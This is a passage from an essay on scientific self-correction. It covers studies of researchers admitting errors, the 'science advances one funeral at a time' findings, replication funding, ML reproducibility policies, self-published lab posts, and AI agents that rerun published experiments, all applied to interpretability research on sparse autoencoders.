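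Readers pay more attention when researchers admit their own mistakes. *Editorial Decisions May Perpetuate Belief in Invalid Research Findings* reports experiments in which belief in a finding dropped sharply when its original authors accepted that new data had invalidated it. Such admissions are rare. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (2021) collected public statements from 13 psychologists who had lost confidence in one of their own findings, and its survey suggests that many more researchers have similar doubts but keep them private. It was therefore unusual for DeepMind to publish its own negative results, and they were probably more persuasive than the same results from a critic would have been.

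The physicist Max Planck thought that scientists rarely change their minds, and that new ideas win when their opponents die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested a version of this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, which studied 452 leading biomedical scientists who died while still active. The researchers used keywords to identify the narrow subfields in which each had worked, matched these with subfields of similar scientists who were still alive, and compared how the number of papers changed in the two groups.

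After a leading scientist's death, former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the scientist's subfield relative to the comparison group, while everyone else published 8.6% more. These other scientists published about 38% more papers that ranked in the most-cited 1%, but no more rarely cited papers. Most of the growth came from papers that cited no earlier work in the subfield, which suggests that newcomers brought ideas from elsewhere.

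Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge the leading scientists, who had seldom kept them away by controlling grants or journals. Fewer than 1% of these scientists sat on grant review panels at the US National Institutes of Health. Outsiders also arrived more slowly where the surviving collaborators were close-knit or held influential positions.

The study measures who enters a field, which does not show how fast the field corrects its mistakes, since newcomers can be wrong too. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their results to sciences with a different structure. Interpretability resembles the close-knit subfields they studied, because a few laboratories and mentors have trained or employed many of its researchers. But some of the most influential people in the field ran the damaging tests of sparse autoencoders themselves. Reluctance among outsiders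 might help explain why nobody ran those tests earlier, though a shortage of good public dictionaries would also have delayed them.

### Paying for tests

Evidence on funding rules is much scarcer, because funders have seldom tried rules that would speed up correction. *The Weak Spots in Contemporary Science (and How to Fix Them)* says that funders rarely pay for replications and mentions a Dutch grant programme as an exception. *Replication marketplaces would help science to become more self-correcting* (2024) reports that replications remain very rare in the behavioural sciences. More money would surely produce more replications, but the citation studies give reason to doubt that researchers would respond to the failed ones.

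*Demystifying Open Science in health psychology and behavioral medicine* describes a more promising arrangement that some funders and journals have tried. They consider a grant application and a registered report together, so researchers can get both funding and a promise of publication before they have results. This could remove two reasons to prefer a positive finding. The benefit reported so far is less paperwork for researchers, which is not evidence of better science.

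Funders can also pay for an adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree design a test together and say in advance which results would count against each side. The Templeton World Charity Foundation funded one between supporters of two theories of consciousness. The results, published in *Nature* in 2025, contradicted some predictions of both theories, but the dispute continued. One project can't show whether adversarial collaborations settle disputes faster than ordinary research does. They might suit the disagreement over sparse autoencoders, because critics and defenders could agree on a task and a baseline before anyone trained an autoencoder.

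### Checklists and workshops in machine learning

Machine learning conferences have mostly tried to make experiments easier to repeat. In 2019 NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist and encouraged authors to share their code. Joelle Pineau and colleagues, who organised the programme, reported that nearly 75% of accepted papers came with code that year, up from about half the year before. There was no comparison group, and code sharing was already becoming more common, so the policy may explain only part of the increase.

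Shared code also doesn't make a comparison fair. The checklist includes questions about the number of runs and how researchers chose their settings. Researchers could answer every question well for a paper on sparse autoencoders and still compare their dictionary only with other dictionaries.

Other venues give researchers somewhere to publish disappointing results. Since 2020, the workshop series I Can't Believe It's Not Better has invited papers on ideas that failed. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, which opened in 2022, asks reviewers whether the evidence supports the claims and does not require a new method to beat the best existing one. NeurIPS also hosted workshops in 2020 and 2021 that accepted proposals before researchers had run their experiments, much like registered reports. These venues may help a field drop weak methods sooner, but that is unproven, and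 a small workshop may reach few of the people who use the method.

### Laboratory posts

Interpretability researchers often publish on a laboratory's website or a forum, which is faster than going through journal review. In the sample of van den Akker and colleagues, psychology papers took about 260 days on average from submission to acceptance. If DeepMind had submitted its negative results in March 2025 and kept them private during a review of that length, other researchers would have learned of them around the end of the year. Teams can also post results that are too small or untidy for a conference paper.

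When a laboratory posts its own results, nobody outside it has to approve the work. Journal reviewers can ask for a missing baseline or reject an overstated conclusion. Readers of a post can object, as Sam Marks did to the DeepMind study, but the laboratory has already chosen which results to show and doesn't have to answer. Readers also can't tell how many disappointing experiments the laboratory never posted.

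Researchers who self-publish can release positive results as quickly as negative ones. Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* on its own website, so no journal reviewer could insist on a comparison with linear probes. The other founding paper on sparse autoencoders in language models also lacked that comparison, even though it passed peer review at a major conference.

A preprint can appear about as quickly and still go through review later. Laboratories can also invite criticism before they publish, as Anthropic did with its paper on the Jacobian lens.

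### Agents that rerun published work

AI agents could greatly reduce the work of testing published results. In 2024 Zachary Siegel and colleagues released CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents rerun the code from 90 published papers and answer questions about the output. The best agent they tried completed 21% of the hardest tasks. In December 2025 Sayash Kapoor, one of the benchmark's creators, declared it solved after Claude Opus 4.5 got about 95% of those tasks right.

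In April 2025, OpenAI released PaperBench, a harder test in which agents must rebuild the experiments of 20 machine learning papers without the authors' code. The best agent in the original tests scored 21%. Agents have become far more capable since, so the work of repeating an experiment is much less of an obstacle than it was in 2024.

These benchmarks measure whether an agent can repeat a result, not whether researchers would hear about a failed replication or change their work in response. The psychology studies suggest that many would not. Repeating an experiment also doesn't test its design. Most of the reconstruction scores from 2024 would probably be the same if an agent reran the code.

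Agents would help more if researchers asked them to add null tests and stronger baselines. In a whole-text comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues, the apparent advantage of autoencoder probes shrank only when the team improved the baseline. An exact rerun of the original comparison would have confirmed that advantage.
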